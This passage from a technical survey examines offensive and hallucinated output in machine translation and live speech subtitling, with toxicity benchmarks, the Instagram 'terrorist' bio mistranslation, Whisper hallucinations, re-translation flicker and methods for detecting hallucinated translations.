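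The model often translated terms for sexual orientation with the right meaning but the wrong tone. In Spanish and Catalan, for example, it translated "queer" as a slur for gay men, turning a neutral or even proud description into an insult. Each descriptor appeared in about 780 sentences, and the number of offensive translations of "queer" ranged from 24 in Catalan to 374 in Kinyarwanda, so the same model translated the word offensively in some sentences but not in others.

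The study found no relation between a language's rate of added toxicity and its translation quality. The correlation was −0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.12. The quality scores came from a different test set, because HolisticBias has no human reference translations, and this mismatch or faulty word lists could hide a real relation. Even so, a good average quality score for a language is no reason to expect little added toxicity.

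### How often the detector was wrong

Native speakers checked every flagged sentence in eight of the target languages, counting the two Chinese scripts separately. They also checked a sample of unflagged translations in each language. The last two columns show results from the same check on the same model's translations of FLORES-200, a set of ordinary, mostly formal sentences.

| Target language | HolisticBias: flagged | False alarms | Missed in the sample | FLORES-200: flagged | False alarms |
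|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 0 of 279 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 29 | 0 of 280 | 2 | 1 |
| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | – | 2 of 280 | 0 | – |
| French | 898 | 1 | 8 of 276 | 0 | – |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0 of 271 | 0 | – |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 0 of 273 | 9 | 9 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 7 of 279 | 2 | 2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 0 of 255 | 23 | 19 |

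On HolisticBias, about 94 percent of the alarms were correct, and most of the false ones came from Persian and Kinyarwanda. On FLORES-200, 32 of the 37 alarms were false. Both tests used the same detector and model, but real insults were so rare in the ordinary sentences of FLORES-200 that false alarms outnumbered them. An organiser who runs a word list over the subtitles of a polite conference can expect a similar result.

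The low number of missed insults is weak evidence that ETOX misses few, because the native speakers were told to report only variants of words already on the list, such as a missing plural. They ignored insults that the list did not cover in any form and sentences that were insulting without a rude word. Even so, the French sample contained eight missed cases, or 2.9 percent. The sample came from the kinds of sentences most likely to go wrong, so this rate can't be applied to the whole set. But if the true rate were even a tenth of that, ETOX would have missed more French insults than it found.

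### Mistranslation or hallucination?

The "gangly" and "chubby" examples show that both kinds of error happen, but not which is more common. To investigate this, Costa-jussà and colleagues used ALTI+ to link each flagged word to the source word that contributed most to it. That source word was part of the descriptor in 75.6 percent of the flagged sentences, a fixed word of the template in 17.4 percent, and the noun in 7.0 percent. These links alone do not prove mistranslation, since ALTI+ links every word to some part of the source, even words with no basis in it.

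They therefore also looked at the total source contribution and treated a value below 40 percent as a sign of hallucination. Among the words linked to descriptors, 45.6 percent of the toxic ones had a source contribution above 40 percent, compared with 54.8 percent of the harmless ones. They conclude that mistranslation causes a good proportion of added toxicity and that hallucination probably contributes to the rest.

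The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers give it only modest support. The limit is close to the average source contribution for all words, 39.0 percent, and 45 percent of the harmless words also fell below the limit. The mean for descriptor words was 40.1 percent if they were toxic and 40.7 percent if they were not. This difference was statistically significant in 84 percent of the languages, but with hundreds of thousands of sentences per language, even a tiny difference can be significant. Xu and colleagues found that hallucinations can have a normal source contribution, which is another reason not to read 45.6 percent as the share of mistranslations.

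A second sign of trouble was instability. Each descriptor appeared in the same template with 30 different nouns, and a model that knows the descriptor should translate it in much the same way each time. The researchers measured the variety with Gini impurity:

G = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of the sentences in which the model used translation i. G is 0 if the model always uses the same word and 0.90 if it uses ten different words equally often. When G was above 0.90 and the source contribution was below 40 percent, 0.60 percent of the translations had a toxic word linked to the descriptor, twice the overall rate of 0.30 percent.

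This supports the idea that insults are more likely when the model is guessing. It would be a poor way to detect toxic translations, however, because it would flag 11.0 percent of all translations and catch only 22.3 percent of the toxic ones. Costa-jussà and colleagues say they mean it as an explanation, not a detection method.

### Offensive words in the training data

A model must also learn offensive words somewhere, and the NLLB researchers suspected training pairs in which only one side contains an insult. Costa-jussà and colleagues ran ETOX over their parallel corpora and found that such pairs came largely from mismatched sentences. The same kind of noise produced detached hallucinations in Raunak's experiments.

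The 2022 study tested the idea by training separate models from English into the eight languages in the table above, with and without the unbalanced pairs. Removing every pair whose two sides had different numbers of listed words cut the flagged translations from 2,320 to 247 in Spanish, from 1,167 to 129 in Basque and from 3,697 to 70 in Kinyarwanda. Translation quality hardly changed. A milder filter, which removed only pairs that differed by more than one listed word, worked far less well, and flagged translations rose to 1,373 in Basque.

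This is the best evidence that faulty pairs are a cause, because the output changed when the researchers changed the training data. But they used the same word lists to filter the data and to count the insults, so part of the drop may only mean that the models had seen the listed words less often. Insults not on the lists could have remained.

### Ordinary sentences and speech

HolisticBias is designed to provoke insults, so its rates are too high to represent most events. In the eight languages that people checked, 0.35 percent of the HolisticBias translations contained a confirmed insult. FLORES-200 has about 1,000 test sentences per language, and its five confirmed cases are about 0.06 percent of the translations in those eight languages. This second rate is a very rough estimate because it rests on five sentences, four of them in Kinyarwanda.

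Meta also measured added toxicity in SeamlessM4T, a family of models that translate speech directly. For the first large version, *SeamlessM4T* (2023) reports an average rate of 0.15 percent on FLEURS, a set of recordings related to FLORES. On HolisticBias, the rate was 0.19 percent for translation into text and 0.13 percent for translation into speech. In one example from *Seamless*, a Portuguese speaker describes herself as "a dark and stupid sister" in version 2's translation.

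*Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages* (SEAMLESS Communication Team, 2025) compared two versions with a baseline built on the speech model Whisper. For translation from English, the baseline passed Whisper's transcripts to an NLLB model. The table shows the results for translation into text, averaged over only the directions in which toxicity appeared, so they are higher than averages over all directions.

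| System | FLEURS into English, ETOX | FLEURS from English, ETOX | HolisticBias, ETOX | HolisticBias, MuTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper baseline | 0.21% | 0.23% | 0.32% | 0.39% |
| SeamlessM4T, large | 0.20% | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.37% |
| SeamlessM4T, version 2 | 0.22% | 0.16% | 0.15% | 0.39% |

Version 2 had half the baseline's rate on HolisticBias when measured with ETOX, but the same rate when measured with MuTox. Version 2 may have produced fewer listed words but just as many insulting sentences, or one of the detectors may be wrong. With rates this low and detectors this unreliable, a small difference between two systems means little until people have checked the flagged sentences.

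Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements in *Omnilingual MT*. They built OmniTOX, a successor to MuTox with a better encoder, and raised the average AUC over 30 languages from 0.80 to 0.86. The encoder covers more than 1,600 languages, but labelled test data existed for only those 30, and their AUC scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.97.

Instead of looking for a toxic translation of a harmless sentence, they measured how much the score rises between source and target:

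Δ = (z_target − μ_target) − (z_source − μ_source)

Here z is the classifier's score before it becomes a probability, and μ is the average score for harmless sentences in that language. Subtracting μ is necessary because the classifier gives some languages higher scores regardless of content. The software flagged a translation if Δ was above a limit that about 5 percent of harmless pairs would exceed, and the estimated probability of toxicity was above 20 percent.

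The test used BOUQuET, a set of professionally written, harmless sentences, in 207 languages.

| System | Type | Flagged into English | Flagged from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 3 billion parameters | Dedicated translation | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | General language model | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| OMT-NLLB | Dedicated translation | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA | Language model adapted for translation | 0.52% | 0.06% |

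Alastruey and colleagues conclude that none of the systems adds a meaningful amount of toxicity, though they warn that BOUQuET may not be the right material to provoke it. The figures are rates of flagged output, which may include false alarms, so the true rates may be lower still. But the classifier judges single sentences and can miss an insult that depends on earlier ones.

The general-purpose Gemma model did at least as well here as the older NLLB model, which is dedicated to translation. This is consistent with the hostile output in Bansal's study, because that output came from a few languages, which can have little effect on an average over 207 languages.

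At a rough rate of 0.06 percent for clean sentences, an event with 1,000 subtitles in each of five languages would show about three offensive subtitles. A bad transcript could easily raise that number, and none of these tests covers a main stage with poor sound.

### "Terrorist" in Instagram biographies

A low average rate of offensive errors is less reassuring if those errors affect a particular group. In October 2023, shortly after the start of the Israel–Hamas war, the technology news site 404 Media reported on a video by a TikTok user who had tested Instagram's "See translation" button. His Instagram bio contained only the English word "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah* ("praise be to God"). Instagram translated it as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom".

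When he translated the Arabic phrase alone, he got "Thank God", which is correct. After he posted the video, the output for the full biography changed, but it still contained "Palestinian terrorists". He was not Palestinian and ran the test because a friend had noticed the problem.

Meta apologised and told reporters that it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations" in some products. It attributed the output to a bug in automatic translation, according to Arab News' *Instagram issue apology for labeling some Palestinian user-profiles as 'terrorist'* (2023). When Meta apologised, users were already accusing Instagram of hiding pro-Palestinian posts, according to AllSides' *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios* (2023), which summarises a BBC report. Meta denied intentional censorship.

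The output was both a hallucination and added toxicity, because nothing in the biography corresponds to "terrorists" or to a fight for freedom. A word list would have been a poor defence, because "terrorist" is a normal word in news reports.

Nobody outside Meta knows the cause. Six days after its apology, Meta had still not explained the error, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. Some users suspected a disgruntled employee or political interference. Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought the training data was a more likely cause. They conjectured that the model had learned from web text in which people often call Palestinians terrorists, and that the word "Palestinian" next to Arabic script triggered this association. Nicholas argued that the association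 must have been somewhere in the training data, because nothing in the biography suggests it.

The TikTok user's test fits this conjecture, since the error disappeared when he removed "Palestinian" and the flag. The source was also very short and mixed two languages, which gave the model little context. But one person's test can't separate the effect of the word from that of the flag, or rule out a faulty training pair that contained the whole sentence. The model Instagram was using is also unknown. Meta had published both NLLB and SeamlessM4T by then, but it did not tell 404 Media whether the button used either.

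Nicholas also asked whether the error was a one-off or a sign of bias in the data, and whether any bias was in the English or the Arabic data, because the fix would depend on the answer. Bhatia called on companies to disclose at least which models they use, which languages those models were trained on and where the data came from.

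## What live speech adds: sound, recognition errors and unfinished sentences

Meta's toxicity tests used written sentences or fairly clear recordings. At a live event, the translation model works from a speech recogniser's transcript and usually has to start before the speaker has finished the sentence.

### From the microphone to 42 languages

ELITR's live system was a chain of programs that the project partners ran on their own computers. Kocmi and colleagues describe the route for a Czech speaker:

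1. Speech recognition turns the sound into Czech words.
2. A punctuation program divides the words into sentences.
3. A translation model turns the Czech sentences into English.
4. A second model translates the English into 42 languages.
5. The audience reads each translation on a web page.

The microphone picks up music, echoes and other voices along with the speaker. The recogniser may turn these sounds into words or miss some of the speaker's words because of them. Bojar and colleagues report that ELITR's English recogniser had a word error rate of 37 percent on recordings about auditing, the subject of the congress the project was preparing for. On lessons from Khan Academy, an online school, the rate was 55 percent. The punctuation program receives the right and wrong words as one stream of text.

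That program has to divide the words into sentences, because translation models are designed for complete ones. It works from the words alone, so "thank you mister novak has the floor" could become "Thank you. Mister Novak has the floor" or "Thank you, Mister Novak. Has the floor?" Anyone in the room would know from the speaker's intonation which was meant. Recognisers that divide speech by its sound also make mistakes. *Segmenting Subtitles for Correcting ASR Segmentation Errors* (2021) describes systems that split one sentence in two or run two together, and reports that correcting these boundaries improved the translation.

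The translation model treats whatever it receives as a sentence. Because there are two translation steps, a wrong English word from the first goes into all 42 languages, while the second may produce an inappropriate word in only one. The models also tend to restore standard word order, which hides the speaker's emphasis.

ELITR could display the result in a subtitle view, which showed two lines of text, or a paragraph view, which showed more, with finished sentences in black and sentences that might still change in grey. Bojar and colleagues point out that people can often recover from a recognition error in their own language, because the wrong words still sound a little like the right ones. Translation errors lack this clue, and two lines are too little context to reconstruct the meaning. The paragraph view provides enough context, but it also keeps an obscene or laughable word on the screen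 for a long time.

### A misheard name

In the ELITR test that produced "As for my girl, she is the floor of yours", the original began with "Mister" and, according to Kocmi and colleagues, included a German name. The speaker was presumably inviting this man to speak, since "the floor of yours" is close to "the floor is yours".

The recogniser seems to have replaced an unfamiliar name with common English words that sounded roughly similar. After "my girl", "she" was a likely next word. The result looks like a complete sentence, so the punctuation program had nothing to correct. An accurate translation was then about the worst outcome, because it would carry the insult into every language and a list of offensive words would not catch it.

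An English reader might work out what had happened by saying the subtitle aloud. In Czech, "floor" would probably become *podlaha*, the surface people walk on, which sounds nothing like the original phrase. The man would see only that he had been called a girl on the organisers' screen. Kocmi and colleagues say that no reader of a translation could guess where the offence came from.

Speech systems often get names wrong. *Who Are We Talking About?* (2022) gives the example of "Mr Allister" becoming "Mr Muhammadi". For languages in its training data, a multilingual system produced the right name or a slight misspelling in 66 percent of cases, and a different person's name in about 15 percent. In most of the rest, it left the name out or wrote ordinary words instead, as ELITR's recogniser did. Arkhangorodsky and colleagues explain that the videoconferencing system MeetDot trains part of its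 recogniser on artificial sentences containing the participants' names to try to prevent such errors.

### Swear words in children's videos

Recognisers can also turn harmless speech into plainly offensive words. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, studied about 7,000 English-language videos from popular children's channels on YouTube. For each video, they compared YouTube's automatic captions, which use Google's recogniser, with a transcript they made with Amazon Transcribe.

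The researchers combined an existing list of offensive words with 76 taboo words from a field study of children's swearing. They then removed any word that appeared at least five times in the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar films rated suitable for all ages. At least one of the remaining 1,301 words appeared in about 39 percent of the YouTube captions and 52 percent of the Amazon transcripts, according to the paper's counts for each channel. But many of these uses were probably harmless, such as "ho" in a video about Santa Claus.

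Ramesh and colleagues therefore picked out 16 words that are inappropriate for children in any context. Nearly one in ten videos had at least one of these words in one of its two transcripts. Two people then listened to 100 randomly chosen passages where five of the worst words had been transcribed, and found that none of the words had actually been spoken. There could still be a few real cases outside this sample, but they probably make up less than about 3 percent of such passages.

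The figure of one in ten needs a large qualification, because viewers on YouTube would have seen YouTube's captions, and the counts for the 16 words add up to only 57 for YouTube, compared with 813 for Amazon. The study is therefore better evidence of what a commercial recogniser can do than of what children saw. The Amazon figure still matters for live events, because a subtitling company could use either service.

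The recognition errors were often small, such as "craft ideas" becoming "crap ideas" and "strong and brave like Heracles" becoming "strong and rape like Heracles". Ramesh and colleagues list background music, songs, children's voices and second-language speakers among the likely causes. Amazon's software also gives each word a confidence score, but many of the swear words scored high, so hiding only low-scoring words would not have removed them.

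Ramesh and colleagues then tried to repair the transcripts. They removed the offensive word and had a language model choose a replacement from words with a similar spelling or sound. The best combination restored the right word in 25 percent of the Amazon errors and 28 percent of the YouTube errors, even though they tested only errors that a single word could fix. About 15 percent of that model's first choices for Amazon, and 17 percent for YouTube, were also inappropriate. Another model, BERT, gave "porn" a higher probability than "corn" as the ending of "I love".

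If such a transcript goes to a translation model, the swear word is already in the source, so a filter that checks only for offensive words added in translation would let it through.

### Text from silence and noise

The recognisers produced transcripts for many of the children's videos that contained no speech. Researchers have studied this fault closely in Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Its decoder generates text piece by piece, as a translation decoder does, but from sound. When the sound contains no speech, the decoder falls back on what usually comes next in a text, and often produces a fluent sentence.

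Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested several versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. The table compares the standard large model with a version that Malaysian developers trained further, partly on recordings without speech. The last row comes from a separate test on clips that contained spoken phrases.

| Test | Clips without speech | Whisper large-v3 | Malaysian version |
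|---|---|---|---|
| Words written over room noise | 42 | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Words written over music | 600 | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Words written over other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | – | 69.8% | 41.1% |

The Malaysian version wrote much less text, but it also missed more real speech. It had apparently learned to write less in general, rather than to distinguish speech from noise. Zolkepli had better results by also training on computer-generated speech containing phrases that models typically invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best of these models wrote words for 2.4 percent of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7 percent of spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8 percent of a separate set of real recordings without voices.

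Other measurements vary widely. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found invented text on 86.9 percent of their clips without speech, and lowered this to 27.3 percent by adjusting the model's internal numbers. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues that found 40.3 percent for the same model. The studies used different clips and may have counted invented text differently. In Zolkepli's test, for example, the rate rises to 100 percent if a lone full stop counts as output.

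Newer recognisers also have this fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested systems on noise recordings that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2 percent of the files, and FunASR for 29.3 percent.

Whisper can invent text even when a recording contains speech. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained an entire invented phrase or sentence, and 38 percent of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for longer.

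The rate of these recognition errors varies widely with the setting. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips in which a recogniser wrote words where a separate program detected no speech, or repeated an item at least six times. This happened in 54.7 percent of clips from a collection of noisy YouTube audio, 2.9 percent of clips from meetings with distant microphones, and 0.05 percent of clips from parliamentary speeches. The rate at a fair with live music is probably somewhere between the first two, though nobody has measured it.

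Live systems can put a voice detector in front of the recogniser so that it receives less silence and noise. Whisper's own software also has settings that suppress doubtful output, but Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models at scale, does not offer them. Whisper does not explain the output at the student fair, because OpenAI did not release it until 2022.

### Translating before the sentence ends

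Even a perfect transcript arrives a few words at a time. A system that waits for the end of each sentence falls behind the speaker, and one that starts earlier has to translate without knowing how the sentence ends. The problem is hardest between languages with different word orders. *Tagged End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation Training using Simultaneous Interpretation Data* (Ko, Fukuda and colleagues, 2023) describes how human interpreters handle it when translating from English into Japanese, which normally puts the verb last. For "I bought a pen", an interpreter may say the Japanese for "I bought" and then add "a pen", which sounds slightly unnatural but saves time.

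ELITR used re-translation. Whenever the recogniser or the punctuation program updated the text, the model translated the current sentence again from the beginning, and the new version replaced the old one. The method works with ordinary translation models, but they are trained mostly on complete sentences and tend to complete an unfinished one.

*Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a German sentence that means "New drugs may slow ovarian cancer". The first three columns come from the paper. The fourth, added here, shows what would happen if the system withheld the last three words until the sentence was complete.

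| Time | German text so far | English on the screen | With three words withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | Neue Arzneimittel könnten | New Medicines | (nothing) |
| 3.5 s | Neue Arzneimittel könnten Eierstockkrebs | New Medicines may be ovarian cancer | New Medicines may |
| 4.2 s | Neue Arzneimittel könnten Eierstockkrebs verlangsamen | New Medicines may slow ovarian cancer | New Medicines may slow ovarian cancer |

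In the German sentence, the verb for "slow" comes last. Before the verb arrived, the model supplied "be" instead, and for 0.7 seconds the audience would have read that new medicines may be ovarian cancer. *Dynamic Masking for Improved Stability in Online Spoken Language Translation* (Yao and Haddow, 2020) gives an example in which a model translated the word "Several" as the German for "Several times". When the text grew to "Several years ago", the model discarded the whole translation and started again.

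Readers see these corrections as flicker. Arivazhagan and colleagues measure it by erasure, the number of words that the system must delete from the end of the old version before it can write the new one:

erasure = length of the old version − length of the beginning that both versions share

In the medicine example, the old version has six words and shares the first three with the new one, so the erasure is 3. The normalised erasure is the total erasure divided by the length of the final text, here 3/6 = 0.5.

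This measure treats all words alike, so replacing "be" counts as much as replacing an obscenity in the same position. Arivazhagan and colleagues, like most researchers, score the quality of only the final text, so the usual quality scores miss temporary errors completely. A system could show an insult for half a second in every talk and still get an excellent score. Half a second is long enough to take a photo, and in the student fair case it was the photos that spread.

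### Withholding the last words

Most flicker happens near the end of the text, where the translation depends on words the speaker has not yet said. The simplest remedy is to withhold the last k words until the sentence is complete. In the medicine example, k must be at least 3 to keep "be" off the screen.

A second method favours the earlier translation. At each step, the system mixes the model's probability for a word with a bonus for the word it chose last time:

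score = (1 − β) × probability + β × (1 for the earlier word, 0 for any other)

With β = 0.5, the earlier word always scores at least 0.5 and every other word at most 0.5. A better word can then replace it only if beam search keeps the better word and the words that follow score high enough to make up the difference. This steadies the text, but it can also preserve a bad first guess. When the German verb arrived, "be" would have started with an advantage over "slow".

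Arivazhagan and colleagues tested both methods on English talks with German subtitles. Lag is the average time between a spoken word and the final version of its translation.

| Method | BLEU | Lag | Words erased per final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain re-translation | 20.40 | 4.13 s | 2.11 |
| Favouring the earlier translation | 20.03 | 3.00 s | 0.72 |
| Withholding 10 words | 20.40 | 5.98 s | 0.53 |
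| Both, withholding 5 words | 20.17 | 4.11 s | 0.12 |

In plain re-translation, the system erased more than two words for every word in the final text. Using the bonus and cutting the last words together eliminated nearly all of this erasure without extra delay. The combination works well partly because the bonus, as Yao and Haddow describe it, applies only to the words left after the cut, so the least certain guesses get no advantage.

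A fixed k adds unnecessary delay when the translation is already stable. Yao and Haddow instead guess the next source word, translate the sentence with and without it, and show only the beginning that both translations share. If a guess after "Several" changes the German completely, the audience sees nothing yet. This caused less flicker than a fixed k at the same delay, although the experiments used correct transcripts rather than the output of a real recogniser.

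Developers can also train the translation model on unfinished sentences. *Don't Discard Fixed-Window Audio Segmentation in Speech-to-Text Translation* (2022) found that this reduced flicker because the model was less likely to invent an ending. Yao and Haddow also found that it improved translations of unfinished sentences but often worsened translations of complete ones.

MeetDot combined several of these methods. It had room for about three lines of 60 characters over each speaker's video, and it usually withheld the last four words. But it withheld nothing at the start of an utterance, because Arkhangorodsky and colleagues wanted a caption to appear as soon as somebody began to speak. That is sensible for conversation, but it shows the first words when the model has the least context, as in the "Several" example. The system also sent text to the translation model less often, faded words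 that were likely to change, and scrolled the lines smoothly. From English into Chinese, it erased 0.21 words per final word with the developers' own translation model and their better recogniser, compared with 2.69 with Google's services, which did not allow them to favour the earlier translation.

Other systems, which researchers call streaming systems, never revise. They only add words to the end of the text, so they have to wait until the next word is reasonably likely to be right. Fewer wrong guesses reach the screen, but any that appear stay there, and the model has to continue the sentence from them. If a streaming system had written "New medicines may be", it could not have gone back to insert "slow". Text that appears one word at a time can also be hard to read, so Karakanta, Papi and colleagues (2021), in *Simultaneous Speech Translation for Live Subtitling*, trained their systems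 to predict where each subtitle should break as well as its wording.

### Direct systems and current practice

A direct system needs no separate punctuation program and can in principle use the speaker's intonation, but it can still misrecognize words. *Token-Level Serialized Output Training for Joint Streaming ASR and ST* (2023) examined a single model that writes the transcript and the translation together. When the model transcribed an Italian verb meaning "to martyr" as one meaning "used", the English translation had the wrong meaning too. The model also wrote "finals" instead of "semifinals" in both languages.

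Direct systems can invent text as well. Ko and colleagues' English–Japanese system sometimes produced "(Applause)" over and over, which they trace to the subtitles of TED talks in its training data. They deleted text in brackets and stopped the output once the same sequence of three pieces had appeared three times. A purely direct system also produces no transcript, so an operator who sees a strange subtitle is less able to tell whether the system misrecognised the speech or mistranslated it.

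The choice of recogniser can matter more than the choice between a cascade and a direct system. The table shows some results from *Hearing to Translate*, which compared 22 systems. The scores are automatic estimates, out of 100, of the quality of translation from English. Aya is a language model that translates the recogniser's transcript.

| System | Type | Clear single sentences | YouTube clips with background noise |
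|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | Direct | 88.6 | 26.6 |
| SeamlessM4T + Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 36.6 |
| Whisper + Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 66.2 |
| Voxtral | Speech language model | 94.7 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech language model | 94.4 | 66.3 |

The two cascades were equal on clear sentences but almost 30 points apart on the YouTube clips. The clips were 30 to 50 seconds long, so length may have caused part of the gap. The best speech language models matched the better cascade on both the clear sentences and the clips. All the systems worked from recordings, so they didn't have to keep up with a speaker.

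IWSLT, a conference on spoken language translation, holds an annual competition in live translation. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) reports that cascades did best there in 2025, which is partly why its team chose a cascade again. The 2026 rules allowed an average lag of up to two seconds in one category and four in the other.

Direct systems are competitive, though. *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation as CUNI Submission* (2026) describes one that did better than the organisers' cascade from English into Italian at every delay tested. That cascade was only a baseline, so the result does not show that direct systems now beat the best cascades. *SimulU* (2026), a speech-to-speech translation method, had the best overall quality in its own comparison with strong cascades, at a delay of one to two seconds.

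*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a current cascade that processes sound in steps of 0.85 or 1.5 seconds, using Qwen3-ASR to transcribe and Google's Gemma 4 to translate. The competition it entered allowed re-translation, but the team only added words at the end. The team says operators of real systems prefer this because flicker could disturb readers. Commercial products may work differently from this competition entry, but it shows how the risks can combine. A Qwen3-ASR model was among those that wrote text for a quarter of the noise recordings. If such text gets past any voice detector and is translated, a display that only adds words cannot remove it.

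## Checking a sentence against its source before showing it

A live system can briefly hold back each translation and compare it with the text the translation model received. This comparison can expose an invented sentence made of harmless words, which a filter that sees only the output cannot do. Researchers have built many such detectors. Each scores the translation, and the operator sets the threshold for raising an alarm.

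### What the detectors compute

The detector that needs the least computation uses the model's probability for its sentence. The decoder has already computed a probability for every piece of the sentence, so the detector only has to average the logarithms, which takes almost no time. If every piece has a probability of 0.5, the average is −0.69, and at 0.1 it is −2.30.

Low average scores often accompany hallucinations, but they also accompany correct translations of rare or very short texts. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from English into Spanish. "Kemet.", an ancient name for Egypt, correctly stayed "Kemet." and scored −2.76. A date and time became a sentence about a social security bill and scored −2.40. Any threshold that catches the invented sentence also flags the correct one. Letting a hallucination through is more dangerous for an audience than flagging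 a correct translation. This can happen with a stock sentence, which can get a high probability whatever the source was because each word follows easily from the words before it.

Source contribution separates these two examples well. The average ALTI+ estimate was 0.69 for "Kemet." and 0.23 for the social security bill. Computing the estimate takes extra time and requires access to the network's internal numbers, which users of a commercial translation service normally lack. Source contribution also misses hallucinations that draw heavily on a few source words, like those Xu and colleagues found.

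A third detector compares attention patterns. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) measures how much attention would have to move, and how far, to turn a new translation's pattern into that of known good ones. The translation model already produces the attention weights, but the comparison needs a large store of good translations. Dale and colleagues collected about 600,000 for each translation direction. They also found that about 75 percent of the attention usually went to the end-of-sentence marker, which may hide the useful differences, but leaving the marker out barely helped.

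Cross-language sentence similarity needs no access to the translation model. An encoder such as LaBSE turns the source and the translation into two lists of numbers, a and b, and the detector computes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a as a vector. The result is 1 if the lists point the same way, and it should be low for unrelated sentences. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that similarities between reference translations and randomly chosen other ones clustered near zero. The encoder processes the source once and each translation once, so checking translations into 42 languages takes 43 short computations per source sentence.

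This method detects a change of subject but is poor at detecting short additions. In one Spanish translation, "Speaker of the House" became the equivalent of "Speaker of the House of Representatives". The annotators counted the extra words as a hallucination, but the similarity was still 0.96. An audience wouldn't mind this addition, but an added insult of the same length might lower the score only slightly more. Vasileva and Sim also found LaBSE inadequate for detecting small additions that stay on topic.

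Quality estimation models learn from human ratings of translations. BLASER 2.0-QE, for example, uses a sentence encoder's output to predict a rating from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning), which should take about as long as a similarity check. But an estimator trained to judge general quality can be poor at detecting hallucinations. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the older COMET-QE scored 7 to 9 points lower than a detector built on source contributions, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

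### A language model as judge

A language model can judge whether a translation matches its source if it is prompted with both sentences. The prompt needs careful wording. Wu and colleagues used separate prompts for different faults and had the model answer each with 1 or 0. In the prompt for untranslated text, they explained that names and brands may stay as they are, and in the prompt for repetition, they asked only about repetition that the source did not justify.

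*The Two Sides of the Coin*, a 2024 study, shows how a model can mistake a correct translation for a hallucination. Meta's Llama 3 was given a German sentence about a *Wirtschaftsprüferin*, a word that can only mean a female auditor, and two English versions, one with "male auditor" and the other with "female auditor". It picked the second as the hallucination because it supposedly added a detail. It also flagged converted units and reformatted dates, and its answers depended heavily on the prompt. Llama 3 is long outdated, and the best models of 2026 would probably judge the auditor example correctly.

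According to Vasileva and Sim, a 2024 study by Benkirane and colleagues found that language models beat BLASER-QE on well-resourced languages and roughly matched it on the others. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025), like the Llama 3 test, had models pick which of two versions contained a hallucination. A live system has only one version and must decide whether anything is wrong with it, so a model's success at picking the worse of two is weak evidence of how often it would raise false alarms.

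A judge of this kind is probably the slowest check, since a large model has to process the prompt and both sentences and then write an answer. In a system that uses re-translation, any check has to run on every new version of a sentence, because the audience sees the unfinished versions too.

### HalOmi: 18 translation directions

To compare detectors, Dale and colleagues had a small NLLB model translate encyclopaedia-style sentences and online comments in 18 directions. They chose some translations at random and others because existing detectors gave them bad scores. For each language, one professional translator marked the hallucinated words and a second reviewed the marks. Both had passed a 15-example test. The translators counted a word as a mistranslation rather than a hallucination if they could think of any reasonable connection between it and a source word.

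The collection has 2,865 translations, each graded by how much of it is hallucinated: none, one or two words, a larger part, or nearly everything. A detector's score is the percentage of pairs with different grades that it puts in the right order, so guessing gives about 50. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for each translation direction, along with those of its own detector.

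| Detector | Extra work per sentence | Well-resourced languages | Poorly resourced languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | Almost none | 88 | 70 |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | Analysis of the network's layers | 78 | 71 |
| Attention pattern | Comparison with stored patterns | 53 | 56 |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | Encoder | 89 | 66 |
| Quality estimation (BLASER-QE) | Encoder and rating | 89 | 79 |
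| Word alignment (OTTAWA) | Encoder and word matching | 91 | 67 |

OTTAWA tries to match each word of the translation to a source word. Ordinary alignment programs are designed for sentences in which nearly every word has a match, so they may pair "cat" in the source with an invented "dog" in the translation. Huang and colleagues add an empty word to the source, and a translated word can be matched to it when no other source word fits better. A translation is more suspicious when more of its words are matched to the empty word.

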